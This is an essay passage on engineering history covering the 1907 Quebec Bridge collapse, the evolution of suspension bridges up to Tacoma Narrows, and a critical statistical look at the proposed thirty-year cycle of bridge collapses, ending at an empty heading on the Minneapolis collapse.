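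On 27 August the inspectors measured chord 9-L in the anchor arm and found it more than two inches out of line. It had moved by over an inch in about a week. The foreman said he would stop work, but changed his mind overnight. Hoare, the only senior engineer who could reach the bridge, let him go on and wrote to Cooper that stopping would have a bad "moral effect" and might cost them their workmen for the season. Arthur Birks, the contractor's resident engineer, who later died in the collapse, argued that the bend must be an old one because the calculated stress was still far below the planned maximum.

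The men at the site chose not to telegraph or telephone the measurements, apparently because the workmen were already anxious. McLure instead took the news to New York, where he saw Cooper shortly after 11 on the morning of 29 August. Cooper, who mistakenly thought work had stopped, telegraphed the Phoenix office in Pennsylvania to add no more load. McLure had promised to wire the decision to the bridge but did not. Deans found Cooper's telegram at about three in the afternoon and waited for McLure to arrive. The bridge fell at almost the same minute that the two men and their colleagues agreed to put off any action until the morning.

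The commissioners' figures imply 75 deaths, while Invention & Technology gives 74. The commissioners concluded that nothing done after 27 August could have saved the bridge, but that better judgement might have saved the people on it.

### Why the chords failed

The collapse began in chord 9-L and its twin on the other side of the bridge. Each had four tall ribs, and the latticing that held the ribs together was too weak. When a column bends slightly, its load tends to bend it further, and the latticing has to resist. On the day of the collapse, Szlapka calculated this effect for 9-L. The chord was carrying about 14 million pounds, or 18,000 pounds on each of its 780 square inches, and he took its bend as an inch and a half. According to the Royal Commission, his result showed that the rivets in the latticing were already at their maximum permitted stress. He and Deans still approved the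 decision to keep building.

The designers had not scaled up the latticing with the load. Chord 9-L had more than two and a half times as much steel in its cross-section as the chord at the shore end of the same arm, yet both had the same latticing. For its size, the Quebec chord the commissioners examined had less latticing and fewer rivets than the chords of any earlier bridge they compared it with.

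Cooper's higher stress limit cannot be the whole explanation, because 9-L failed at a stress below the 21,000 pounds he permitted, before any train had crossed the bridge. Under the older American rule, the chord would have had about a third more steel, which would have made it stiffer and might have kept it standing for longer. But the latticing could still have been too weak, because engineers had no rule for its strength that had been tested on columns of this size.

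### Confidence, money, absence and missing tests

The lack of testing best explains the technical failure. The contractor tested about seventy full-size eyebars, but according to the commissioners, the designers never arranged the special studies needed to confirm their judgement. A week after the collapse, the journal Engineering News, as quoted in Invention & Technology, likewise criticized engineers for moving from ordinary columns to enormous ones while "we apply the same rules". As with the Dee bridge, engineers had used rules outside their range of validity.

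Shortage of money is the strongest alternative to confidence as an explanation for the thinner margin. The company awarded the contract in 1900 but could not pay for serious design work until the government agreed to back its bonds in 1903. The drawing office then had to hurry to keep the workshop supplied, which is partly why nobody recalculated the weight. Cooper also wanted to make his changes without asking the company for more money. The commissioners nevertheless found that the engineers' errors did not come from a wish to save money. They pointed out that the contractor was paid by the pound and so had no reason to make the bridge too light. But cost may still have influenced Cooper's choice of stresses, and his letters suggest that it did.

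Cooper's absence mattered most in the last three weeks. He was nearly seventy and in poor health, and he rarely left New York. The commissioners recorded several visits to the site while the foundations were being built and none once the steelwork began, though American Scientist says he never visited. His fee was too small to pay for a proper staff, and he spent time on details that a junior could have handled. An experienced engineer at the bridge could have ordered the men off it on 27 August. But the chords were too weak long before then, and Cooper had approved their design from his office.

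Work continued despite these problems because people trusted Cooper and the designers. The commissioners wrote that Cooper's involvement "produced in general a false feeling of security", and that everyone treated his approval of a plan as final. The government preferred his judgement to Douglas's written objection, and Birks trusted the designers' calculations over the bend in front of him. Quebec is therefore a case of past success eroding safety margins, though mainly because success reassured people. The higher stresses were adopted at least partly to reduce cost. The past successes were also those of Cooper, Szlapka and smaller bridges, since nobody had yet built latticed columns like these and seen them last.

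### The second bridge

The commissioners believed that engineers could build a safe bridge of the same span, but only by using considerably more metal than they would need if they understood large columns better. The replacement opened in 1917 with the same 1,800-foot span and much heavier compression members. Its designers also changed how the parts went together. On the first bridge, many joints in the lower chords touched along only one edge when first assembled. Bolts held them until the growing load pressed them shut, and some were still unriveted in August 1907. The new designers arranged the bracing in a K shape, largely because this let the builders close and rivet every compression joint before adding more steel.

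According to American Scientist, the cantilever bridge no longer competed with the suspension bridge as the preferred form for the longest spans after 1907.

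## Suspension bridges from Brooklyn to Tacoma Narrows

A suspension bridge carries its deck on cables draped over two towers. In the early nineteenth century, wind wrecked so many of these decks that British railway engineers avoided the design. They also feared that a locomotive would make a flexible deck sag and then have to climb out of the dip. John Roebling, a German-born engineer working in the United States, studied the same failures to learn what a bridge needed to survive a storm.

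### Roebling's three protections

Roebling, whom Petroski quotes, called storms "unquestionably the greatest enemies of suspension bridges" and set out to build one that could carry trains over the windy Niagara Gorge. Robert Stephenson, the designer of the Britannia Bridge, wrote to him, "if your bridge succeeds, mine is a magnificent blunder". The Niagara bridge opened in 1855 and lasted until the 1890s, when locomotives became too heavy for it.

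In his final report Roebling attributed its success to "Weight, Girders, Trusses, and Stays". Weight makes a deck hard for a gust to move. Girders and trusses run along the deck and keep it from bending into waves. Stays are straight cables that slope from the towers to the deck and limit any movement that begins. These protections overlap, so a bridge can remain steady without one of them, but that is little evidence of whether the others could safely be left out too.

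Buonopane and Billington (1993) found in *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* that the movement of early bridges in the wind strongly influenced engineers to adopt the stiffening truss. But the first theory of the truss treated it much like an ordinary beam, and engineers came to judge its size by the traffic it had to carry.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | Deck stiffening | Approximate width (feet) | Span divided by width | Weight per foot (pounds) |
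|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 1883 | 1,595 | Trusses and stays | 85 | 19 | – |
| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 | 40-foot trusses | 118 | 14 | – |
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | None | 106 | 33 | 31,000 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 25-foot trusses | 90 | 47 | 21,300 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 11-foot plate girders | 74 | 31 | 11,000 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8-foot plate girders | 39 | 72 | Under 6,000 |

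The designers of the Williamsburg Bridge left out the stays but used very deep trusses. Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, left out the trusses and relied on weight. The Golden Gate's designers put trusses back, but two years later the Bronx-Whitestone had shallow solid girders and about a third of the George Washington's weight per foot. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had very little of any of Roebling's protections. Petroski points out that many bridges of the late 1930s served remote places that needed only two lanes, which made them narrow as well as light.

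### Deflection theory

Designers had a good scientific reason for using thinner decks. When a line of trucks stands on one half of a suspension bridge, that half sinks and the other half rises. Under the older elastic theory, engineers calculated the forces as if the cable kept its original shape, so the truss had to resist most of the bending. Deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published in 1888, accounts for the cable and deck moving together. A cable under high tension resists changes in its shape, just as a taut clothesline sags less under a wet shirt than a slack one.

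Engineers can write the bending in the truss at any point as:

M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

M₀ is the bending that traffic would cause without the cable. H is the cable's horizontal pull from the bridge's own weight, and h is the extra pull from traffic. The height of the cable's curve at that point is y, and v is how far the deck sinks there. Elastic theory leaves out the last term, which matters most on long, heavy bridges, where H is very large. Such bridges therefore need less stiffness from the truss.

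The equation also implies that a more flexible truss sinks further, which makes v larger and the bending in the truss smaller. In a PBS interview, the Princeton engineer David Billington said that other designers had used the theory to trim trusses they already had in mind, while Ammann saw that he could change the form of the bridge. Ammann expected a much more slender truss to save $10 million on a $40 million bridge. When the plan shrank to a single deck, he used the theory to justify a deck with almost no stiffness.

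Ammann was right about traffic. If vehicles add 1,000 pounds to each foot of a bridge that weighs 31,000 pounds per foot, they increase the load by about 3%. On a bridge that weighs 6,000 pounds per foot, the same vehicles increase it by about 17%. The George Washington Bridge gave no known trouble before its owners added a second deck in 1962, but Billington called it a bad model for the lighter bridges that followed.

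The equation describes steady downward loads on the deck. Engineers treated wind separately, as a steady sideways push, and by that standard the Tacoma bridge was strong. STRUCTURE magazine reports that it was designed for winds of 120 miles per hour. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the 42-mile-per-hour wind that destroyed the bridge pushed on it only about an eighth as hard. Neither the equation nor the wind calculation included a force that changes as the deck twists.

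### A cheaper bridge for Tacoma

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first designed a conventional bridge across the Tacoma Narrows with 25-foot trusses and a 2,600-foot span. The federal Public Works Administration thought his $11 million estimate was too high, and the state hired Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer and a leading authority on deflection theory. Eldridge later claimed that Moisseiff and his partners had gone to Washington and offered a bridge for $7 million. The agency's head denied having recommended anyone. The government eventually provided $6.4 million, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022).

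Moisseiff replaced the trusses with 8-foot plate girders, which are solid upright walls of steel, and lengthened the main span to 2,800 feet. He also reduced the sag of the cables from 260 feet to 232. The horizontal pull in a cable is roughly wL²/8f, where w is the weight per foot, L the span and f the sag. For the same weight, his design therefore had about 30% more pull than Eldridge's, though his lighter deck offset some of this increase. Moisseiff was replacing stiffness in the deck with stiffness in the cable, which was reasonable under traffic.

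Three engineers reviewed the plans in August 1938. They did not have time to check the stresses in the cables and girders, but wrote that "we have full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They admitted that the narrow deck had no precedent, but believed deflection theory had proved that the only limit on narrowness was how far the bridge could sway sideways without alarming drivers. They cited the George Washington Bridge as a striking demonstration that a long span could do without a truss, and thought the Tacoma span could be even longer at the same width.

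This is stronger evidence of success-driven erosion than General Pasley's reported remark about the Dee bridge. The reviewers put their reasoning in writing before the collapse, and they relied partly on the good record of an earlier bridge. That bridge weighed more than five times as much per foot as the one they reviewed, so its record did not cover their case. They understood that weight mattered, but they mistakenly considered only steady loads when they argued that the flatter cable would compensate.

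Another reviewer, Theodore Condron, recommended that the state seriously consider widening the bridge before signing a contract, but added that he was not qualified to check the design of so long a suspension span. Like Robert Douglas at Quebec, he had a sound objection but much less standing than the man he was questioning, in this case Moisseiff. Moisseiff had worked on the Manhattan, George Washington and Golden Gate bridges, but only as a consultant. Tacoma was his first suspension bridge as chief structural engineer.

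Lack of money, more than confidence, explains why the state wanted a lighter bridge. Eldridge objected to the changes and complained that "the men who held the purse-strings" had made the decision. But experienced engineers thought the cheaper bridge was safe because of past success.

### Warnings from moving bridges

Several of the new bridges moved in the wind before Tacoma Narrows opened. According to a summary by the forensic engineer Sean Brady, Sibly and Walker listed movements ranging from small undulations on the Golden Gate to potentially destructive ones on the Thousand Islands Bridge between New York State and Ontario. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine also began to undulate soon after they opened in 1939. Engineers disagreed about the cause and the remedy, but apparently none thought a bridge was about to fall.

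At Tacoma the deck moved enough during construction to make workers seasick. David Glenn, the Public Works Administration's field engineer, refused to approve the finished bridge, citing faults in its design, but his superiors overruled him. The bridge opened on 1 July 1940. Drivers saw cars ahead disappear behind waves in the road, and people came to ride across the bridge, which they called Galloping Gertie.

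The state's toll bridge authority took the movement seriously. It asked Frederick Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the problem on a 54-foot model. Workers fitted hydraulic buffers and diagonal ties, and anchored the side spans to concrete blocks with cables that snapped in the first windstorm. Moisseiff told the authority that his Deer Isle and Bronx-Whitestone bridges had moved in a similar way, though less. He apparently had no solution. Because those bridges were still standing, their movement made Tacoma's seem normal, when it could have prompted an urgent search for a fault they all shared.

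Eldridge, who had opposed the design, defended the bridge's safety to a newspaper. He argued that a four-foot bounce could not strain the span because its centre was designed to rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed. But a span bends far less sharply when all of it slowly rises or falls with the temperature than when short waves move along the deck. His argument also did not cover twisting, which nobody had yet seen on the full-size bridge.

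By early November Farquharson had recommended rounded casings on the outside of the girders so that the wind would no longer hit a flat surface. The authority had already ordered the steel when the bridge fell.

### The collapse and its cause

On the morning of 7 November 1940, the wind rose from 38 to 42 miles per hour, and the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rippled up and down 38 times a minute. Around ten o'clock, a metal band slipped at mid-span, where it held the short ties to the north cable. Within moments the deck was twisting 12 times a minute, with one half of the span tilting left as the other half tilted right. STRUCTURE magazine (2022) reports that the road tilted by as much as 45 degrees each way. Most of the main span fell into the water shortly after eleven. Three people had crawled to safety, and the only death was a spaniel left in a car.

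A calculation by the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan, described in *Still Twisting* (Petroski, 1991), contradicts the simple resonance explanation of the collapse that many physics textbooks have given. In simple resonance, small pushes build up a large motion if they are timed to match it, as when you push a child on a swing once per swing. The textbook explanation is that the pushes came from vortices, swirls of air that break away in turn from the upper and lower edges of a blunt object as wind passes it. At 42 miles per hour, these vortices would have formed about once a second. The deck was twisting once every five seconds, so the pushes would have come at the wrong times.

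Billah and Scanlan blamed a second kind of vortex, which the twisting itself produced. As the deck tilted, it disturbed the air, and the disturbed air pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving, so the pushes were automatically in time with the motion. In most structures, friction removes a little energy from every swing, an effect called damping, and a motion dies away once nothing drives it. Above a certain wind speed, the air supplied the twisting deck with more energy than friction removed, and the damping became negative. Even if each twist were only 0.5% larger than the one before, the motion would double in about 140 twists, or less than 12 minutes.

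In Farquharson's model tests, vertical waves stopped growing at a certain size, even in stronger winds, but twisting had no such limit. Four months of vertical bouncing had therefore given no evidence about the twisting that destroyed the bridge. The bouncing had probably made people less worried, because the deck had often moved alarmingly and had always settled down.

### What the federal board concluded

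The federal government appointed Ammann, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and the bridge engineer Glenn Woodruff to investigate. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), they concluded that Moisseiff's design was safe against every steady force engineers usually considered, but that the bridge failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy from changing forces. They doubted that extra stays would have saved it.

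The board did not settle the mechanism. Von Kármán had at first blamed vortices, but the report called resonance with them very improbable and attributed the vertical motion mainly to turbulence in the wind. It also noted that twisting, once started, tended to grow at higher wind speeds.

Ammann and his colleagues on the board found the federal agencies "entirely justified" in relying on the consultants' experience and reputation, whereas the commissioners at Quebec had criticized the reliance on Theodore Cooper. The board's finding may be fair to officials who were not bridge specialists, but it is harder to accept for the engineers who were hired to check the design.

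### Whether the designers ignored history

Billington reopened the question of blame in *History and Esthetics in Suspension Bridges* (1977). He argued that the design of the George Washington Bridge relied on the questionable assumption that a deck needs no vertical stiffness, and that this "led directly to the failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge". He thus shifted part of the responsibility from Moisseiff to Ammann, one of the most admired bridge engineers of the century. Other engineers published a series of replies.

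Billington thought designers had neglected evidence that was already in print. William Provis published an article in 1841 on the wind's effects on the Menai Strait suspension bridge. In 1854 the Wheeling Bridge in West Virginia, then the longest suspension span in the world, fell in a storm. A newspaper report, reprinted in the University of Houston's *Forgetting Failure*, described the deck "lunging like a ship in a storm" before it twisted and fell. Wind later destroyed two more suspension bridges near Niagara. Farquharson began his report on Tacoma with these failures. In another PBS interview, Billington said this was exactly the right approach, and that designers who knew the old cases would have thought differently about their own bridges.

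The 1941 board had written in the engineers' defence that they had not realized that forces which destroyed "much lighter and shorter" bridges could affect one as large as Tacoma Narrows. By this account, they knew that wind had destroyed older bridges but thought only small, flimsy ones were at risk. That belief was reasonable in 1931, when the George Washington Bridge seemed to confirm it and the last of the Niagara failures was more than forty years old. It was much less reasonable for Tacoma Narrows, a two-lane bridge whose designer had removed most of the weight.

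Ammann also argued that a structure of unprecedented size raises problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide. He wrote that engineers must then rely on judgement and accept some failures as a necessary part of progress. He had an interest in this conclusion, because he had designed both the George Washington and the Bronx-Whitestone bridges. But according to Billington, he also acknowledged that the George Washington had started the trend and said that he would now do it differently.

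Ammann's argument holds for the mechanism, which engineers did not explain properly until decades later, but it is weaker for the missing protections. Roebling could not have calculated negative damping either, but he knew that wind had broken light, flexible decks, so he made his own heavy and stiff. Moisseiff could have drawn the same lesson without new theory, although he would have had to persuade the state to pay for a heavier, stiffer deck.

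It is still unclear whether designers forgot the old failures or dismissed them. *The Design Climate for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, another chapter of Petroski's *Design Paradigms*, leaves both possibilities open by saying that some designers "forgot or ignored" the principles behind the bridges they were extending. Sibly and Walker thought that Roebling's methods had worked so well that by the 1900s designers probably no longer considered aerodynamic failure. The 1938 review partly supports them, since it discusses wind, but only as something that might push the bridge sideways and frighten drivers. Better teaching of history might have helped if designers had forgotten the failures, but if they knew the cases and thought them irrelevant, they needed a test that could prove them wrong.

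### Slender decks after wind testing

The board recommended more research, which it expected to allow more economical designs. Engineers were cautious at first. The replacement bridge at Tacoma, opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep and open gratings in the road that let air through.

The Bronx-Whitestone, the bridge most similar to Tacoma Narrows, did not collapse. Its deck was nearly twice as wide and about twice as heavy per foot, but it moved noticeably for most of its life. *History and Aesthetics of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge* (2006) describes four rounds of changes, which began in 1940, 1946, 1988 and 2003. Engineers added stays in the first round and trusses in the second. In the last, they replaced the trusses with light, wedge-shaped fairings that smooth the flow of air. The trusses had helped protect the bridge against wind, but by then engineers could test what would replace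 them.

British engineers had already gone further with the Severn Bridge, between England and Wales, which opened in 1966. After wind-tunnel tests, they chose a hollow steel deck shaped like a flattened aircraft wing. It is about 10 feet deep on a span of 3,240 feet, a ratio of 1 to 324. Tacoma's ratio was 1 to 350, so the Severn deck is almost as slender. But it behaves very differently because air flows smoothly around it and a closed box is hard to twist. A shoebox, for example, is much harder to twist with its lid taped on than with it off.

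The tests covered only the effects of wind. Traffic on the Severn Bridge grew heavier than its designers had expected, and fatigue damaged the hangers, the cables that connect the deck to the main cables. Engineers had to replace the hangers and strengthen the bridge in the 1980s and early 1990s.

Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge opened in 1998 with a record span of 6,532 feet. Its engineers kept deep trusses and tested a model about 40 metres long in a specially built wind tunnel, but they lowered the factor of safety of the main cables to 2.2, from the 2.5 used on earlier large Japanese bridges. They had stronger steel wire, and more than 90% of the load on the cables was the weight of the bridge itself, which engineers can predict much better than traffic.

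A simplified comparison shows why the lower factor can be reasonable. Suppose a cable carries 100 units of load, 91 from the bridge's own weight and 9 from traffic. With a factor of 2.2, the cable breaks at 220 units, so traffic could grow to 129 units, about 14 times what the designers expected. On a shorter bridge with 75 units of its own weight, 25 of traffic and a factor of 2.5, traffic could grow to only 7 times the expected load.

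The lower safety factor does give less protection against rust. A cable with a factor of 2.5 can lose 60% of its strength before it breaks under its expected load, and one with a factor of 2.2 can lose about 55%. At Akashi Kaikyo, the engineers also protected the cables from rust by blowing dry air through them.

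## The proposed thirty-year cycle of bridge collapses

Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that famous bridge collapses had come at surprisingly even intervals. The Dee Bridge fell in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the first Quebec Bridge in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and several steel bridges around 1970, so about thirty years separate each disaster from the next. If the interval is real, engineers lose their caution at a fairly steady rate, and they could predict roughly when the next established design will fail. Henry Petroski tried to predict the next failure, first for 2000 and then for 2030.

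### Sibly and Walker's argument

Sibly's thesis dealt with failures in which engineers stretch existing design or construction methods to fit new situations. According to American Scientist, he studied four collapses and discussed 1970 only in his concluding remarks. He also admitted that predicting such accidents would take much more data. Petroski's *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* summarizes the conditions Sibly found before each collapse: longer spans, more slender structures, more confidence in analysis or lower factors of safety, and usually several of these together.

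*Structural accidents and their causes*, which he wrote with Walker, also appeared in 1977. According to Brady, they examined 143 accidents and identified a handful in which a well-established form of bridge had a hidden weakness. In early examples of each form, some factor was "of secondary importance with regard to stability or strength". In later, larger bridges, that factor became the most important one. The designers had provided all the strength the accepted method required, but the method did not account for the new danger.

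| Collapse | Years since the previous one | Established form | Factor that became critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | – | Trussed cast-iron girder | Sideways buckling |
| Tay, 1879 | 32 | Iron truss | Wind |
| Quebec, 1907 | 28 | Steel cantilever | Buckling of compression members |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 33 | Suspension bridge | Wind acting on a moving deck |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | 30 | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates |

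Sibly and Walker offered the timing as "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be a coincidence. They also suggested a possible cause, a communication gap between successive generations of engineers. Petroski and other writers later relied on the interval much more heavily than Sibly and Walker had.

### The Tay Bridge

The Tay Bridge carried a railway across an estuary at Dundee, Scotland. When Thomas Bouch completed it in 1878, it was the longest bridge in the world. On 28 December 1879, its highest girders blew down in a storm while a train was crossing, and all of the roughly 75 people on board died.

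A court of inquiry concluded that the cross bracing and its fastenings were too weak to resist the gale. Bouch had allowed for a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge might have faced that night, equivalent to a wind less than half as fast.

The Tay fits the theory less well than the others. The bridge was very long, but American Scientist points out that none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built. More recent researchers enlarged photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs, the projections that held the tie bars. They concluded that the structure had become loose and swayed under passing trains until fatigue broke the lugs. The president of the court had called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". Poor construction and maintenance can bring down a bridge of any size, so scale may have had little to do with the collapse.

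### The box-girder failures

A box girder is a hollow beam made of steel plates, like the deck of the Severn Bridge. By the late 1960s engineers in several countries were using box girders for long bridges. In November 1969 one in Vienna buckled during construction but did not fall. Three more bridges then failed during construction. Firth's *Learning from history* gives the death tolls as four at Milford Haven in Wales in June 1970, 35 at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne that October, and 12 at Koblenz in Germany in November 1971.

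The thin plates were the weak point, because they could buckle well before the steel yielded. The stress at which a flat steel plate buckles depends on the square of the ratio of its thickness to its width. Doubling the width between two stiffeners without changing the thickness therefore reduces the buckling stress to a quarter.

Real plates are weaker than this calculation implies. A weld shrinks as it cools and compresses the steel beside it, which uses up part of the plate's capacity before the bridge carries any load. Slight dents and bulges from the workshop reduce the capacity further. These imperfections matter little in thick, narrow plates but can be decisive in thin, wide ones. This is a better example than the Tay Bridge of a secondary factor becoming primary.

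At Milford Haven, the builders were using a 70-metre cantilever to move a 150-tonne section into place when a plate over the pier gave way. At the West Gate, two parts of a span differed in height by about 11 centimetres, and the span fell after workers tried to remove the resulting buckle.

A British government inquiry led by Sir Alec Merrison recommended independent checks of the engineer's design and the contractor's method of erection, a clear division of responsibility between engineer and contractor, and enough qualified supervisors on site. Theodore Cooper had successfully opposed an independent design check at Quebec. British bridge engineers still use independent checks, according to Firth, so a rule can preserve a lesson after the people who learned it have retired.

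### The odds of such even gaps

The gaps between the five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the first and last dates are fixed at 1847 and 1970, which are 123 years apart, and the three middle dates fall at random between them, the probability that every gap is at least 28 years is (11/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. The 11 is the number of years left over after four gaps of 28 years. The same method gives (9/93)², or about 1 in 107, for the four collapses Sibly first studied.

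These odds are less impressive than they look because Sibly and Walker chose the five bridges from 143 accidents instead of naming them before looking at the dates. The pool of known collapses is larger still, as Happy Pontist counts at least 440 failures in the engineer Joachim Scheer's catalogue. Suppose only 30 collapses between 1847 and 1970 were famous enough to be candidates for the three middle places. Those 30 contain 4,060 different sets of three. If each set has a 1 in 1,400 chance of being as evenly spaced as the real one, you would expect about three such sets by chance.

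With so many collapses to choose from, it is easy to construct a different cycle. The next table lists six collapses that Sibly and Walker did not use in their cycle.

| Collapse | Year | Years since the previous one | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angers, France | 1850 | – | 226 |
| Dixon, Illinois | 1873 | 23 | 46 |
| Point Ellice, British Columbia | 1896 | 23 | About 55 |
| Quebec, second collapse | 1916 | 20 | At least 11 |
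| Sandö, Sweden | 1939 | 23 | 18 |
| King Street, Melbourne | 1962 | 23 | 0 |

These gaps are about as regular as Sibly and Walker's, but the collapses have no common cause. Soldiers were marching over the bridge at Angers in a strong wind, a crowd had gathered on one side of the bridge at Dixon to watch a baptism, and the steel at King Street cracked on a winter day under a heavy truck. The 23-year interval comes entirely from choosing the cases by their dates.

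Sibly and Walker did not choose their collapses so freely, but a loose definition of a landmark collapse makes the same problem possible. *Minneapolis Bridge Collapse*, a blog post by cheme_wordsmithy (2012), endorsed the theory, but a reader objected that the word "major" lets people pick data to fit the theory.

### Which collapses belong in the series

The best defence of the cycle is that its five collapses have something in common. A collapse is supposed to count only if a mature design met a new kind of behaviour. This rule excludes many famous disasters, including three in which no designer had extended a proven form too far. The Point Pleasant Bridge fell in 1967 because of a crack in an old link. The Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut fell in 1983, ten years after its storm drains were paved over, which let water and dirt reach the steel parts that held up the span, according to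 UNC Charlotte. In 1987 a flood washed away the riverbed under the Schoharie Creek Bridge in New York State.

Most bridge failures have ordinary causes. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* describes a study of more than 500 failures in the United States. Floods and the erosion they cause accounted for almost 53%, and collisions and overloads for another 20%. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* adds that the bridges in that study were 52.5 years old on average when they failed, and that only eight of the 503 failed during construction. Anyone studying how success affects designers has good reason to exclude most of these failures.

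But the rule is hard to apply consistently. The Wheeling Bridge, whose suspension span was the longest in the world when it opened in 1849, fell in a storm in 1854. If it belongs in the series, the first gap is seven years instead of 32. You could exclude it because engineers already knew wind could wreck suspension bridges. By that standard, Tacoma Narrows should be excluded too, since Happy Pontist notes that its behaviour was perhaps forgotten rather than unknown. The Tay Bridge is also doubtful, because its spans were of ordinary length and its workmanship was poor.

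In a fair test, several engineers would see a full list of collapses with the dates removed and mark the ones that meet the rule. If they agreed on a small set and its dates were evenly spaced, the 1 in 1,400 figure would be meaningful. Without such a test, the regularity is weak evidence of a cycle.

### Whether a generation can explain thirty years

Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the series of collapses, even if the series is irregular. Sibly and Walker thought that engineers forgot why a design method worked and where it stopped working, until someone "simply extended the design method once too often". Petroski estimated that a failure fades from memory in thirty years, which Design Observer's *Oops* (2013) describes as one professional generation.

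The designers' ages do not fit a generational explanation well. Cooper was about 40 when the Tay Bridge fell, and Leon Moisseiff was in his mid-thirties when the Quebec Bridge fell. Both were already working as engineers by then, so neither belonged to a new generation that had only heard of the previous landmark collapse. Engineers also retire a few at a time, so a profession's memory of a disaster should fade gradually over about forty years, with no particular reason for the next disaster to come after thirty.

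The relevant period may be how long engineers have been using one type of bridge, since the knowledge they lose concerns that type. But those periods vary widely. The Dee bridge fell about 17 years after engineers began building trussed girders. The Quebec Bridge also fell 17 years after its model, the Forth Bridge, opened in 1890. Tacoma Narrows fell 85 years after John Roebling's Niagara suspension bridge opened. Firth calls box girders a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s. Forgetting is therefore a good explanation for Tacoma Narrows but a poor one for the box-girder collapses, because engineers had had little time to forget what they knew about that type.

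In Petroski's cycle of boldness and caution, each collapse also leads engineers to adopt a new type of bridge. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* lists trusses after the Dee, cantilevers after the Tay, suspension bridges after Quebec and box girders after Tacoma Narrows. The link between the Tay and the cantilever is real, because the Forth Bridge's designers were reacting directly to the disaster, but the later links are weaker. Suspension bridges were already well established when the Quebec Bridge fell in 1907, and engineers went on building them after Tacoma Narrows fell in 1940. Growing scale and fading knowledge can explain why some of these bridges fell, but neither explains why collapses would come at regular intervals.

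### The forecast for 2000

In 1993 Petroski extended the series to 2000, thirty years after 1970, and looked for a type of bridge with a good record and quickly growing spans. The obvious candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. Engineers in Europe had introduced the modern form after the Second World War for spans of up to about 1,200 feet. In an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, Petroski later wrote that spans had passed 1,500 feet by the 1980s and were approaching 3,000 feet in the 1990s.

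Cables also vibrated unexpectedly in the wind, especially when it rained, a warning sign like those on the suspension bridges of the late 1930s. Engineers blamed water trickling along the cables and added spiral ridges to break up the flow. At the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, cables ten inches thick swung as much as four feet from side to side. Engineers there and elsewhere fitted dampers, which work like shock absorbers. Petroski worried that these repairs were making bridge builders confident that they could fix any problem after it appeared.

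No completed cable-stayed bridge had suffered a catastrophic failure by 2004, when Petroski returned to the subject in American Scientist. One possible reason is that engineers responded to the warnings. Sibly and Walker's account depends on people ignoring the early signs of a new behaviour, but many owners of cable-stayed bridges had paid to correct the problems.

### Footbridges as a substitute

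Petroski stood by the cycle, proposing that two footbridges had fulfilled the forecast. Before the Passerelle Solferino, an arch over the Seine in Paris, opened in 1999, its engineers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal whether it would vibrate. It still swayed sideways by two centimetres on its opening day, and the authorities closed it. The Millennium Bridge in London, a very shallow suspension bridge, opened in June 2000 and swayed so alarmingly that it closed after three days. It reopened in February 2002 with dampers.

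The swaying came from ordinary walking. People push down with every step, about twice a second. They also push slightly to one side with the left foot and to the other with the right, so a full sideways cycle takes two steps, or about a second. The designers had considered the downward pushes but not the sideways ones. Both bridges happened to have a natural sideways frequency close to that of the walkers' sideways pushes.

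In a crowd, people's small sideways pushes normally come at different times and mostly cancel out. According to Petroski, once the deck began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, and their combined pushes moved it further. Walkers may not need to fall into step, because someone shifting their weight to stay upright can push a deck in the direction it is already going. Either way, the deck's motion produced the force that increased it, as the twisting did at Tacoma Narrows.

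This is a good example of the process Sibly and Walker described. The sideways force had made no difference on shorter, stiffer footbridges but became critical on long, light ones. The Auckland Harbour Bridge had swayed under a crowd of protesters in 1975, and the Golden Gate Bridge had done the same under the crowd at its fiftieth anniversary in 1987, but footbridge engineers generally regarded these warnings as oddities of road bridges.

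The Millennium Bridge is much less convincing as confirmation of Petroski's forecast. He had expected trouble in a different type of bridge, and the Geophysical Institute reported that he had predicted a catastrophic failure. Fish (2025), in *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt*, distinguishes a collapse, which is sudden and total, from a failure, which can be anything from a worn-out joint to an urgent closure. By these definitions, the Millennium Bridge failed but did not collapse, so including it keeps the predicted date only by applying a looser standard to one case. If a closure followed by repairs is enough to enter the series, many earlier bridges also qualify, and the thirty-year gaps disappear.

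In the 2006 article for AISC, Petroski wrote that the Millennium Bridge might have completed the cycle, in which case the next failure was due around 2030, or that the real failure might be slightly overdue.

### The Minneapolis collapse

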